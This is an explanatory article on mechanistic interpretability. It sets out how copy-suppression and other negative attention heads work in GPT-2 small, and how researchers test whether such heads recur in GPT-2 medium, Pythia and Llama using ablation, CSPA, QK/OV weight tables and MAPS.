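# Copy-suppression, negative and retrieval attention heads across language model families

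## What attention heads do and how they are compared between models

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A model has from about a hundred to several thousand heads, and researchers have identified a specific job for only a minority of them. Negative heads mainly lower a model's confidence in particular words. The best understood of these are copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Retrieval heads do nearly the opposite, copying words from the text into the answer.

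Researchers first explained copy suppression in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and first named retrieval heads in newer models that can process long documents. They have since looked for such heads in several model families (groups of models that share a developer's architecture and training recipe), such as EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models. A type of head could exist in all of these models and still work differently, or matter very little, in some of them.

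### From tokens to predictions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

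Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. Every layer adds to that vector, first through a set of attention heads working in parallel and then through a feed-forward network (MLP). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original embedding and the output of every component so far. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. L10H7 means layer 10, head 7, with both counts starting from zero.

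Heads move information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head spreads its attention over the current and earlier positions $j$, in weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and writes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

into the residual stream, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The weights come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, apart from a scaling constant. A head therefore has four matrices (query, key, value and output), but they only ever act in pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which decides where the head reads. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which decides what the head writes, given where it reads. The split matters in practice, because two heads can attend to the same word and do opposite things with it.

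### Measuring what a head contributes

Most of the tools are easiest to explain with one example sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model must predict the name that appears only once. Later papers often swap the names, which makes "John" the right answer.

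Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 examples was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it a mean probability of only 49% because other words could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, so comparing figures from different set-ups requires checking what each one counts.

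The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. It holds one vector per token. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of Mary's vector with the residual stream at the word "to", after layer normalisation has rescaled that stream.

The logit lens, introduced by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, applies the same matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. For example, applying it at the word "to" after layer 8 would show whether "Mary" already ranks first or does so only after later layers.

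Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to the output of one component. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head makes its own contribution to each logit. For example, a head might add 2 to the logit of "Mary" and nothing to that of "John". This method leaves out the head's effects through later layers. It is also approximate, because layer normalisation rescales the whole sum before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this and got similar results.

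Ablation removes a component's output to see what changes. If removing a head cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the head contributed about one logit to the task. The obvious method is to set the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as if it were constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average keeps the information that a name comes next but not which name. A related method, patching, replaces the output with the head's output on a single other prompt.

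Wang and colleagues used a form of patching that isolates direct effects on the output and found three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, that strongly raised the score of the correct name. They called these heads name movers because they attend to a name and copy it. L10H7 and L11H10 attended to names in the same way but wrote in the opposite direction, which lowered the correct name's score. The work on copy suppression started from these two negative heads.

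### Induction heads

The induction head is the most studied type of attention head with a known function. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just come up again, an induction head raises the logit of B. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B].

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism, which takes two heads, in two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks. A previous-token head in the first layer writes into each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head in the second layer compares the current token with those records. When the current token is A, the best match is the position right after the earlier A, which holds B, and the OV circuit copies B into the prediction. One-layer models have no induction heads because no head can read what another head in its own layer has written.

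This kind of weight analysis is much harder in large models with feed-forward networks, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. An induction head must show prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and copying, which means raising that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass the test by relying on which words usually go together. A clear group of heads scores far above chance, but the scores form a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

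### Why head numbers do not carry over

Looking up layer 10, head 7 in Pythia would not show whether Pythia has a counterpart to L10H7 in GPT-2 small, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all four matrices of head 7 with those of head 3 leaves the model's computation unchanged, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows algebraically. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes a given function develop at a given head position. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that this holds even for two models with the same architecture and training data.

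The layer number is more informative, because a head in layer 10 can use what layer 9 wrote and a head in layer 2 cannot. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models repeatedly from different random starting weights and paired each head with the head in another run whose attention patterns were most similar. Most of the best matches lay at a similar depth. Match quality varied a lot. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The near-perfect figure for early layers is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because heads there also resemble their neighbours, which makes a close match easy to find. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which gives some reason for caution about retrieval heads, which work on far longer texts.

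Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the finished weights of a base model without reordering its heads, so L10H7 in the fine-tuned model descends from L10H7 in the base model. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It compared per-head attention profiles in 67 open models and found the closest agreement between a model and a version trained from it, and the weakest between unrelated models. Finding a head at the same layer and head number in a base model and its chat version is therefore poor evidence of recurrence, because it is largely the same head counted twice.

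*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an apparent exception: a few heads whose removal damages many unrelated tasks. In all the Llama models and two Qwen models it tested, these heads sat in similar places, typically among the last heads of one of the first two layers. The argument from reordering removes the reason to expect such agreement but does not rule it out. Common ancestry could account for some of the agreement among the Llama models, but it is unlikely to explain the Qwen results.

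### Four tests of recurrence

If head numbers can't be used to match heads between models, a claim that a head type recurs has to rest on what the heads do. Trott lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: their function, their position, when they form in training, which other components they work with, and the region of weight space they occupy. The published evidence on the heads discussed here comes mostly from four tests, which address different claims.

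A similar behavioural score is the easiest evidence to obtain. Researchers run the same kind of prompt through each model and score every head by the same rule, as they do with repeated random tokens for induction heads and the retrieval score for retrieval heads. This works on any model with visible attention patterns, whatever its size or tokeniser. Similar scores support the claim that a type of head exists in many models, but they give little information about how the heads produce the behaviour. Trott treats a matching attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for assigning a function to a head.

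It is harder to show that heads in different models have a similar mechanism in their weights. Comparing raw matrices fails because one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the key matrix, leaving attention identical. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that the QK and OV products determine a head's behaviour, so these should be compared instead. Li and Shen do this for independently trained models of the same design, after rotating one model's residual stream to align with the other's. Models of different widths have matrices of different shapes, but each circuit can still be translated into tokens by multiplying it out with the embedding and unembedding. One can then check in each model whether attending to a token raises or lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues summarised this effect with eigenvalues,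 which are mostly positive for a copying head. They warned that this statistic is not proof of copying, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

The claim that heads in different models are equally important requires evidence that removing them has a similar effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ranked heads in four models by how much patching each head's output into another prompt raised the probability of the correct next token in a random sequence. They then mean-ablated the top heads. Llama-2-7b lost the ability to copy nonsense tokens but could still translate words. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b (a model from the Allen Institute for AI) behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear-cut. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's causal score and its attention-based score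 was 0.63, so attention accounts for only about 40% of the variation in causal effect. Removing a head can also understate what it does, because other heads may take over. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name only once the regular name movers are gone.

The share of heads that do a job can be compared between models of different sizes. Raw counts can mislead, because five heads are a sizeable group among GPT-2 small's 144 but a tiny one among a few thousand. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) mapped heads specialised for eight functions in reasoning tasks and found them similarly sparse across architectures, most of all within a family, such as between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Taken alone, a similar share is the weakest of the four tests, because two models can use the same fraction of their heads for a job but do it by different means, and the fraction depends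 on the threshold for counting a head.

### Design differences that complicate comparison

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had to account for this in *Copy Suppression*, because a head that seems to match the model's prediction against earlier words might only be matching similar vectors. The same pattern in the weights would mean something different in a model with two separate matrices.

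Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value matrices and differ only in their queries and outputs. Heads in the same group are therefore not independent examples, and *LEMON* (2026) notes that any renumbering of heads must keep each group together.

GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, whereas Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Qwen use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. With rotary embeddings, the match between two tokens varies with the distance between them, so a single QK matrix no longer describes it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with positions in its residual stream also has a second way to build an induction head, which a rotary model lacks. Two heads could therefore get the same induction score in GPT-2 and in Llama while using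 different algorithms.

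## How copy suppression works in GPT-2 small

Two research groups found attention heads that regularly lower the correct next token's logit, but no one could explain them at the time. These heads look like mistakes because training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct token more likely.

After finding L10H7 and L11H10 in the IOI task, Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads lower the logits of names in general. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first feed-forward network, passed it through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and measured how often the same name was among the top five tokens. The ordinary name movers passed this test more than 95% of the time. L10H7 and L11H10 passed 98% of the time once the sign of their OV matrices was reversed, against 12% for an average head. Both heads therefore copy names almost perfectly, but with the opposite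 sign. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction produces a very high loss in training.

Olsson and colleagues found similar heads in Anthropic's own models. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching, one of the two criteria for an induction head, but had negative copying scores. On a repeated random sequence, these heads attended to the token that was about to recur and lowered its logit. The paper lists them among its unexplained curiosities, and later work calls them anti-induction heads.

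Both findings came from text in which repeating an earlier token is always correct. The missing name in an IOI sentence has already appeared, and so has every token in the second half of a repeated sequence. In ordinary text, a word that has just appeared is often a plausible but wrong prediction.

### Three steps on one sentence

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head's main role is copy suppression, which they illustrated with the sentence "All's fair in love and war". The steps below all take place at the word "and", where the model has to predict "war".

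1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the sentence.
2. **Attention.** L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. **Suppression.** L10H7 writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers that word's logit and leaves more probability for "war".

An invented example with only two possible next tokens shows how this reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Suppose "love" has a logit of 5 and the correct token, "war", has a logit of 4. The probability of "war" is then 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31, even though the logit of "war" has not changed.

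The same change would raise the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 if the sentence did continue with "love". With these numbers, the head helps on average only if "love" is the wrong continuation more than half the time.

McDougall and colleagues give several real cases in which suppression helps. In a passage about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the model was inclined to repeat "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords". In another, about a university in Beijing, it was inclined to repeat "Beijing" where the next word was "Northeastern".

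To see how typical such cases are, they mean-ablated L10H7 and looked at the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. From them they drew a sample and counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the context among the model's ten most likely predictions.
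- That token was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

About 80% of the sample qualified. This is good evidence about the 5% of predictions where the head is most useful, but not about the other 95%, where its effects are smaller and could have another cause.

The head's total benefit is also small. Removing its direct effect on the output raised the average loss by about 0.01, from roughly 3.03. Removing its effects through later components raised the loss by only 0.0016, so McDougall and colleagues focused on the direct effect.

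### Why the head lowered correct answers

Copy suppression explains the behaviour of the negative name movers without any mechanism specific to names. In the IOI task, the ordinary name movers write the correct name into the residual stream. L10H7 then attends to the name's earlier occurrence and lowers its logit, as it does for any other word the model is about to repeat. The reduction is too small to change the model's top prediction.

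If this is right, the negative heads should stop attending more to the correct name than to the other name once the name movers stop predicting it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what L10H7 and L11H10 receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about unrelated people. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a gap in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Their extra attention to the correct name therefore depends on the name movers' copying.

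Copy suppression can also explain anti-induction. When a random sequence repeats, induction heads predict the next token B, and a copy-suppression head attends to the earlier B and lowers its logit. A head that matches repeated prefixes would attend to the same token, but a copy-suppression head need not match any prefix. McDougall and colleagues compared heads on both behaviours and found that those scoring high on one tended to score high on the other, with L10H7 highest on both. They did not examine the Anthropic models in which Olsson and colleagues first saw anti-induction, so copy suppression is a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the heads in those models.

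### What the head writes

Examples can only show what L10H7 does to the words they contain. To cover the whole vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues multiplied out the head's OV circuit into a table of tokens against tokens:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the feed-forward network in layer 0, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix of L10H7, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Read from right to left, the formula takes a token's embedding, passes it through the first feed-forward network, applies the head's OV circuit and converts the result into logits. Each column of the table represents one token the head might attend to and lists how much the head would then add to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token changes that token's own logit.

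McDougall and colleagues call $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ the effective embedding. They use it because later parts of GPT-2 small appear to identify tokens by the output of the first feed-forward network rather than by the original embedding. In one check, they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that network added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers do not seem to depend on the original embedding.

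If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, each diagonal entry should be one of the most negative in its column. The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative out of about 50,000 for 84.70% of tokens, and in the bottom 5% for 98.86%.

These figures assume that the head attends to a single token and that the token's position holds information only about that token. Positions in real text also hold information from the surrounding text. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier one. In 78.24% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. The small drop from 84.70% suggests that the table describes the head's output on real text fairly well.

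### Where the head attends

The OV circuit would suppress any word the head happened to attend to. Copy suppression also requires the head to choose the word that the model is about to predict. A second table tests this, using the head's QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The unembedding now supplies the queries. Each row represents an idealised position where the residual stream contains only the prediction of one token, such as "love". Each column represents a token that might appear earlier in the text, and each entry is the attention score from the row's position to the column's token. In every row, a copy-suppression head should give the highest score to the column for the predicted token. L10H7 did so for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

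GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so a head that only matched similar vectors could also produce a strong diagonal. Some heads do match tokens this way, such as L3H0, a duplicate-token head that attends to an earlier copy of the current token.

McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with queries built from embeddings, which represent the token at the current position rather than one the model is about to predict. The table below shows the median rank of the matching token among all the tokens the head could attend to, where 1 is best. The keys are always effective embeddings.

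| Query | L10H7 (copy suppression) | L3H0 (duplicate token) |
|---|---|---|
| Token being predicted | 1 | About 1,900 |
| Token present at the current position | 64–79 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, which is strong evidence that L10H7 responds to predictions. Similarity between vectors may still play some part, because a rank of 64–79 out of about 50,000 is far better than chance. But name mover heads, which also attend to words that the model goes on to predict, had a median rank no better than 561 in any version of the test.

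### Measuring how much copy suppression explains

The two tables show that L10H7 can perform copy suppression on nearly any word, but not how much of its behavior on real text is copy suppression. To estimate this, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They call this method copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

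A head's output is a weighted sum of one vector from each token it can attend to, and CSPA edits these vectors before the model adds them up:

1. Use the logit lens to see how likely the model considers each token in the context as the next token.
2. Keep the vectors from the 5% of context tokens with the highest predicted probability, and replace all the others with their averages.
3. Reduce each remaining vector to the part that lies along the unembedding vector of its own source token, and keep this part only if it lowers that token's logit.

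In "All's fair in love and", the model strongly predicts "love", so the part of the vector from "love" that lowers this prediction remains. The rest of that vector is removed, along with any information L10H7 took from the less likely words.

McDougall and colleagues then compared the edited model's predictions with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

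$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the original probability of token $i$ and $\pi'_i$ is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero when the ablation changes nothing. They averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and for a full mean ablation of L10H7's direct effect, and combined the two averages into a score:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{MA}}}$$

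The score would be 100% if CSPA left the predictions unchanged and 0% if it changed them as much as removing the head does.

CSPA preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect. Limiting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2%, while limiting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from removing output other than the suppression of the exact word attended to. CSPA did best on the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most, where it preserved 88.1%.

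### How far to trust the 76.9% figure

McDougall and colleagues state that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9% of the head's role. Their own checks suggest more caution, because the figure depends a good deal on the measure used.

KL divergence measures changes across the whole distribution, with most weight on tokens that were already likely, while loss depends only on the token that actually came next. Suppose this token had a probability of 0.0001 and the head cut it to 0.00005. The loss would rise by 0.69, but the token would contribute almost nothing to the divergence. CSPA tends to delete such effects because it keeps only the suppression of relatively likely tokens, and deleting them hardly affects a score based on KL divergence.

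When McDougall and colleagues used loss instead, CSPA recovered 82% of the net change but only 45% of the absolute change. Errors can cancel out in the net figure. If CSPA makes the loss 0.1 too high on one token and 0.1 too low on the next, the net error is zero, but the average absolute error is 0.1. This matters here because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, even when their average effect is useful.

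The 45% figure is therefore the better measure of how well copy suppression explains the head's effect on individual predictions. It rises to 73.3% for the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss. Copy suppression seems to describe the head's large effects well but its many small effects rather poorly.

Scores for other heads give another reason for caution. McDougall and colleagues applied CSPA to every head in layers 9 to 11, most of which are not negative heads. L10H7 scored highest, as expected, but many other heads scored above 50% when the researchers applied the limits on source tokens and on output separately. This is probably partly because a head that mostly attends to words to which the model already assigns high probability loses little when CSPA removes the rest. A score of 50% on either limit is therefore not good evidence of copy suppression, and the difference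 between L10H7's score and those of ordinary heads is more informative than its score alone.

The rule for choosing source tokens is also fairly loose. It keeps the top 5% of tokens in the context, so in a passage of 1,000 tokens it would keep 50 positions, even if the model gave every one of those tokens a low probability of coming next. CSPA could then count the suppression of an unlikely word as copy suppression, which would make the score too high.

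### What the idealised query leaves out

Another limitation of CSPA is that it leaves L10H7's attention unchanged and removes only some of the head's output. It can therefore show that the head attends to words the model is predicting, but not that the head finds them by reading the prediction from the residual stream.

In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the current residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector. At "and", for example, the score for the earlier "love" would depend only on the residual stream's "love" component. They left the head's output unchanged. This version preserved 25% of the head's effect, so the idealised query from the QK table leaves out much of what determines the head's attention.

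McDougall and colleagues improved the result to 61% by letting related forms of a word contribute to its score and by fitting a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary, using text that was not in the final test. Even then, the model's predictions shifted substantially in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of these, the normal head attended most to a capitalised word. They take this to mean that their simplified query misses some cases of copy suppression, especially those involving proper nouns, and not that L10H7 has an unrelated second function. This interpretation fits the 39 cases but leaves the other 18 unexplained.

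The rest of the query remains unidentified. On prompts where the unembedding direction strongly influences the head's attention, the rest of the residual stream tends to as well. If the rest triggered a separate behaviour, one would expect it to matter on prompts where the predicted token did not, but McDougall and colleagues rarely saw this. Both parts also matter in the IOI task, where the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 contribute most to L10H7's stronger attention to the correct name. Slightly more of their influence comes from the part of their output that does not lie along the name's unembedding vector.

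The unembedding direction still has a causal effect. When the researchers added more of it to the query in an IOI sentence, L10H7 attended more strongly to the correct name. The evidence supports the claim that an upcoming repetition draws the head's attention, but part of the signal carrying this information is unknown.

The QK table also idealises the keys. In the cases where L10H7 was most useful, the two tokens that received the most attention got 0.21 each on average. Replacing their keys with versions based only on the effective embedding typically reduced this attention by 0.09. The typical reduction was only 0.06 when McDougall and colleagues used a better approximation, passing each token through the earlier layers while it attended only to itself and the start of the text. Some of the lost attention therefore depends on how layers 1 to 9 process the token itself, which the QK table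 ignores.

These gaps also affect the search for counterparts in other models. A head that suppresses repeated words but relies mostly on the unidentified part of the signal might fail a QK test based on unembedding vectors, even if it behaves much like L10H7 on real text.

### Related word forms

L10H7 often suppresses the token it attends to less than it suppresses a closely related token. In 42% of the attention pairs McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token either shared a root with the attended token or differed from it in capitalisation, singular or plural form, a leading space or how the tokeniser had split the word.

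For example, in a passage about America's private prisons, L10H7 attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". In a recipe that opened with "Wrap", it suppressed "wrapping" where the next word was "sealing". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space comes before it, but has a single token for the word with a space. In another case, L10H7 attended to the fragment "keley" and suppressed the whole word.

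Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so suppressing one also suppresses the others to some extent. McDougall and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation. In these cases, the average cosine similarity between the attended token and the most suppressed token was 0.52, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The vectors are clearly similar, but that does not by itself explain why the head suppresses a related token more than the attended one. McDougall and colleagues suggest the name "semantic copy suppression". The name is broader than the evidence, since all the rules concern forms of the same word and the test does not show that the head would suppress "jail" after reading "prison".

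This behaviour probably accounts for part of the effect that CSPA fails to preserve. CSPA keeps only the output along the exact source token's unembedding vector, so it deletes much of the suppression of "prison" when the head attends to "prisons". The 76.9% figure may therefore underestimate suppression in the wider sense, even though the loose choice of source tokens raises the figure.

### Words that escape suppression

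The tokens L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to". A random sample of the other exceptions included "plainly", "utterly" and "enhance", and very few nouns. Sparing function words makes sense because English repeats them constantly, so a head that suppressed "the" whenever it had already appeared would often suppress the correct next token.

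Function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens in GPT-2 small, so the same output from a head changes their logits less. This may help explain the exception, and L10H7 might spare "the" without having learned a specific rule about function words.

The number of exceptions is uncertain. In their discussion of function words, McDougall and colleagues report 3,724 tokens that the head does not suppress, which implies that it suppresses 92.59% of the vocabulary. Their main analysis gives 84.70%, which would leave about 7,700 exceptions. They do not explain the difference, which could come from a looser threshold for counting a token as suppressed.

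## Finding copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 medium, Pythia and Llama

Head numbers do not carry over between models, so to find counterparts to L10H7, researchers need a test they can run on every head of any model. Some tests score a head's effect on particular tokens while the model reads text, and others use only the head's weights. The results are clearest for GPT-2 and least clear for Llama.

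### Scoring heads on text

McDougall and colleagues built three scores from direct logit attribution. Each takes the amount a head adds to a chosen token's logit and reverses the sign, so a head that lowers the logit by 2 scores +2. The scores use different texts and different tokens:

- On IOI sentences, the token is the correct name.
- On a sequence of random tokens that then repeats, it is the token that comes next in the repeat. This is the anti-induction score.
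- On ordinary web text, it is the token that the logit lens ranks first, and only positions where that token has already appeared in the text count.

The web-text score includes only the part of the head's output that comes from the token's earlier occurrence. If the model is about to predict token $t$ at position $i$, and $t$ also occurs at position $j$, the score is

$$-A_{ij}\; u_t^\top W_O W_V\, x_j$$

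apart from layer normalisation. Here $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention from $i$ to $j$, $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of $t$. Because the score is a product, a low value can mean that the head hardly attends to the repeated token, or that it attends but writes little against it.

The IOI score covers one type of sentence and tracks only the correct name, so it would miss a head's effect on the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found this effect in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the head that did most to help the model prefer the correct name to the repeated one attended to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowered its logit. L10H7 also helps on web text by lowering the logits of wrong repetitions.

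The IOI score also does not measure where a head attends. In one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that lowered the correct name's logit but attended equally to both names. It would count as negative on this score, but its attention does not fit copy suppression.

The anti-induction score cannot distinguish a head that detects the model's prediction from one that matches the repeated prefix. It could also underrate a head that suppresses only certain words, such as proper nouns, because few of the random tokens would be words of that kind.

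The web-text score comes closest to the definition of copy suppression, but it relies on the logit lens. If a model represents its prediction in a form that the unembedding cannot yet decode, the score will miss the relevant positions.

All three scores leave out effects that pass through later layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, found such an effect in Google's Gemma. The late heads had no direct effect on the choice of sign, but removing them on one task still changed the model's preference because they acted through later feed-forward networks. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct, but this may not be true of its counterparts in other models.

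### Scoring heads by their weights

Weight tests cover the whole vocabulary and need no text. The simplest ones reuse the two tables from the analysis of L10H7. The QK test measures how often a head gives its highest attention score to the token the model is predicting. The OV test measures how often attending to a token lowers that token's own logit more than it lowers nearly all other logits.

The QK test assumes that the query contains only the predicted token's unembedding vector, which is a poor approximation even for L10H7. It is also harder to apply to Pythia and Llama because of their rotary embeddings. The OV test works in any of these models but doesn't test whether the head ever attends to a repeated word.

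A test that takes less compute uses the eigenvalues of the OV matrix. A negative eigenvalue means the head reads some direction in the residual stream and writes it back reversed. In a blog post about their 2023 paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that they kept finding heads with mostly negative eigenvalues in Llama models.

Negative eigenvalues do not prove suppression, just as positive ones do not prove copying. Consider an invented vocabulary of two tokens, with this table of effects on their logits:

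$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -3 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are negative (−1 and −2), but attending to the first token raises that token's own logit by 1. Llama-2 poses a further problem because its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, so the head might reverse a token's input embedding without lowering that token's logit.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed the OV test into a general method called MAPS. They turn each head into a table $M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$, where $E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{VO}$ is their notation for the OV matrix and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. Row $\mathbf{m}_s$ lists how attending to token $s$ changes the logit of every token. To test for a relation such as country to capital, they collect a set $D$ of matching pairs $(s,t)$ and compute

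$$\phi(M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(\mathbf{m}_s)\,\big]$$

This is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens the head promotes most. Replacing $\mathbf{m}_s$ with $-\mathbf{m}_s$ gives the share for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens it suppresses most. For copying, each word is paired with itself, so a suppression score of 0.4 with $k = 1$ means the head, when attending to a word, lowers that word's logit more than any other token's for 40% of the words.

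Elhelo and Geva ran this test on more than 400 common words and, separately, more than 100 first names. They set $k$ to 1 for GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi-2, and to 3 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as performing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed. They checked this threshold by testing every relation on random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. Only 5 of the 1,200 random matrices reached it for GPT-2 XL, and none did for the other five models.

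The suppression scores also correlate fairly well with the heads' actual outputs when the model runs. On prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a word, the correlation was 0.71–0.85 for common words and 0.72–0.95 for names. In GPT-2 small, MAPS classified both L10H7 and L11H10 as name suppressors but missed one of the backup negative heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

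The main weakness of MAPS is that it ignores the QK circuit. For example, the weights of L8H11 in GPT-2 small copy 88% of names, but the head copied only 23% on the "document" prompt and 92% on a prompt to repeat names. Similarly, a high suppression score shows what a head would do to a word it attended to, not whether it attends to words the model is about to repeat.

### GPT-2 medium

The clearest match outside GPT-2 small is in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on all 384 heads. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most lowered the correct name's logit in the IOI task.

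The QK test uses only weights and the IOI measurement uses only outputs, so the two have little in common. If the QK test had picked two heads at random, the chance of both being among the three most negative on the IOI measurement would be about 1 in 25,000. The real chance is somewhat higher because late heads are more likely to stand out on both measures, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation.

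The QK test did not single out the third negative head. That head might suppress the name for a different reason, or it might rely on the unidentified part of the query signal, as L10H7 partly does. GPT-2 medium has the same architecture and training data as GPT-2 small, so this result shows recurrence only within one family.

### Pythia and the SoLU and GELU models

Pythia is a harder test because, besides its rotary embeddings, it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and EleutherAI trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McDougall and colleagues still found copy suppression in Pythia, though it was weaker, so copy suppression does not depend on dropout or on a shared embedding matrix.

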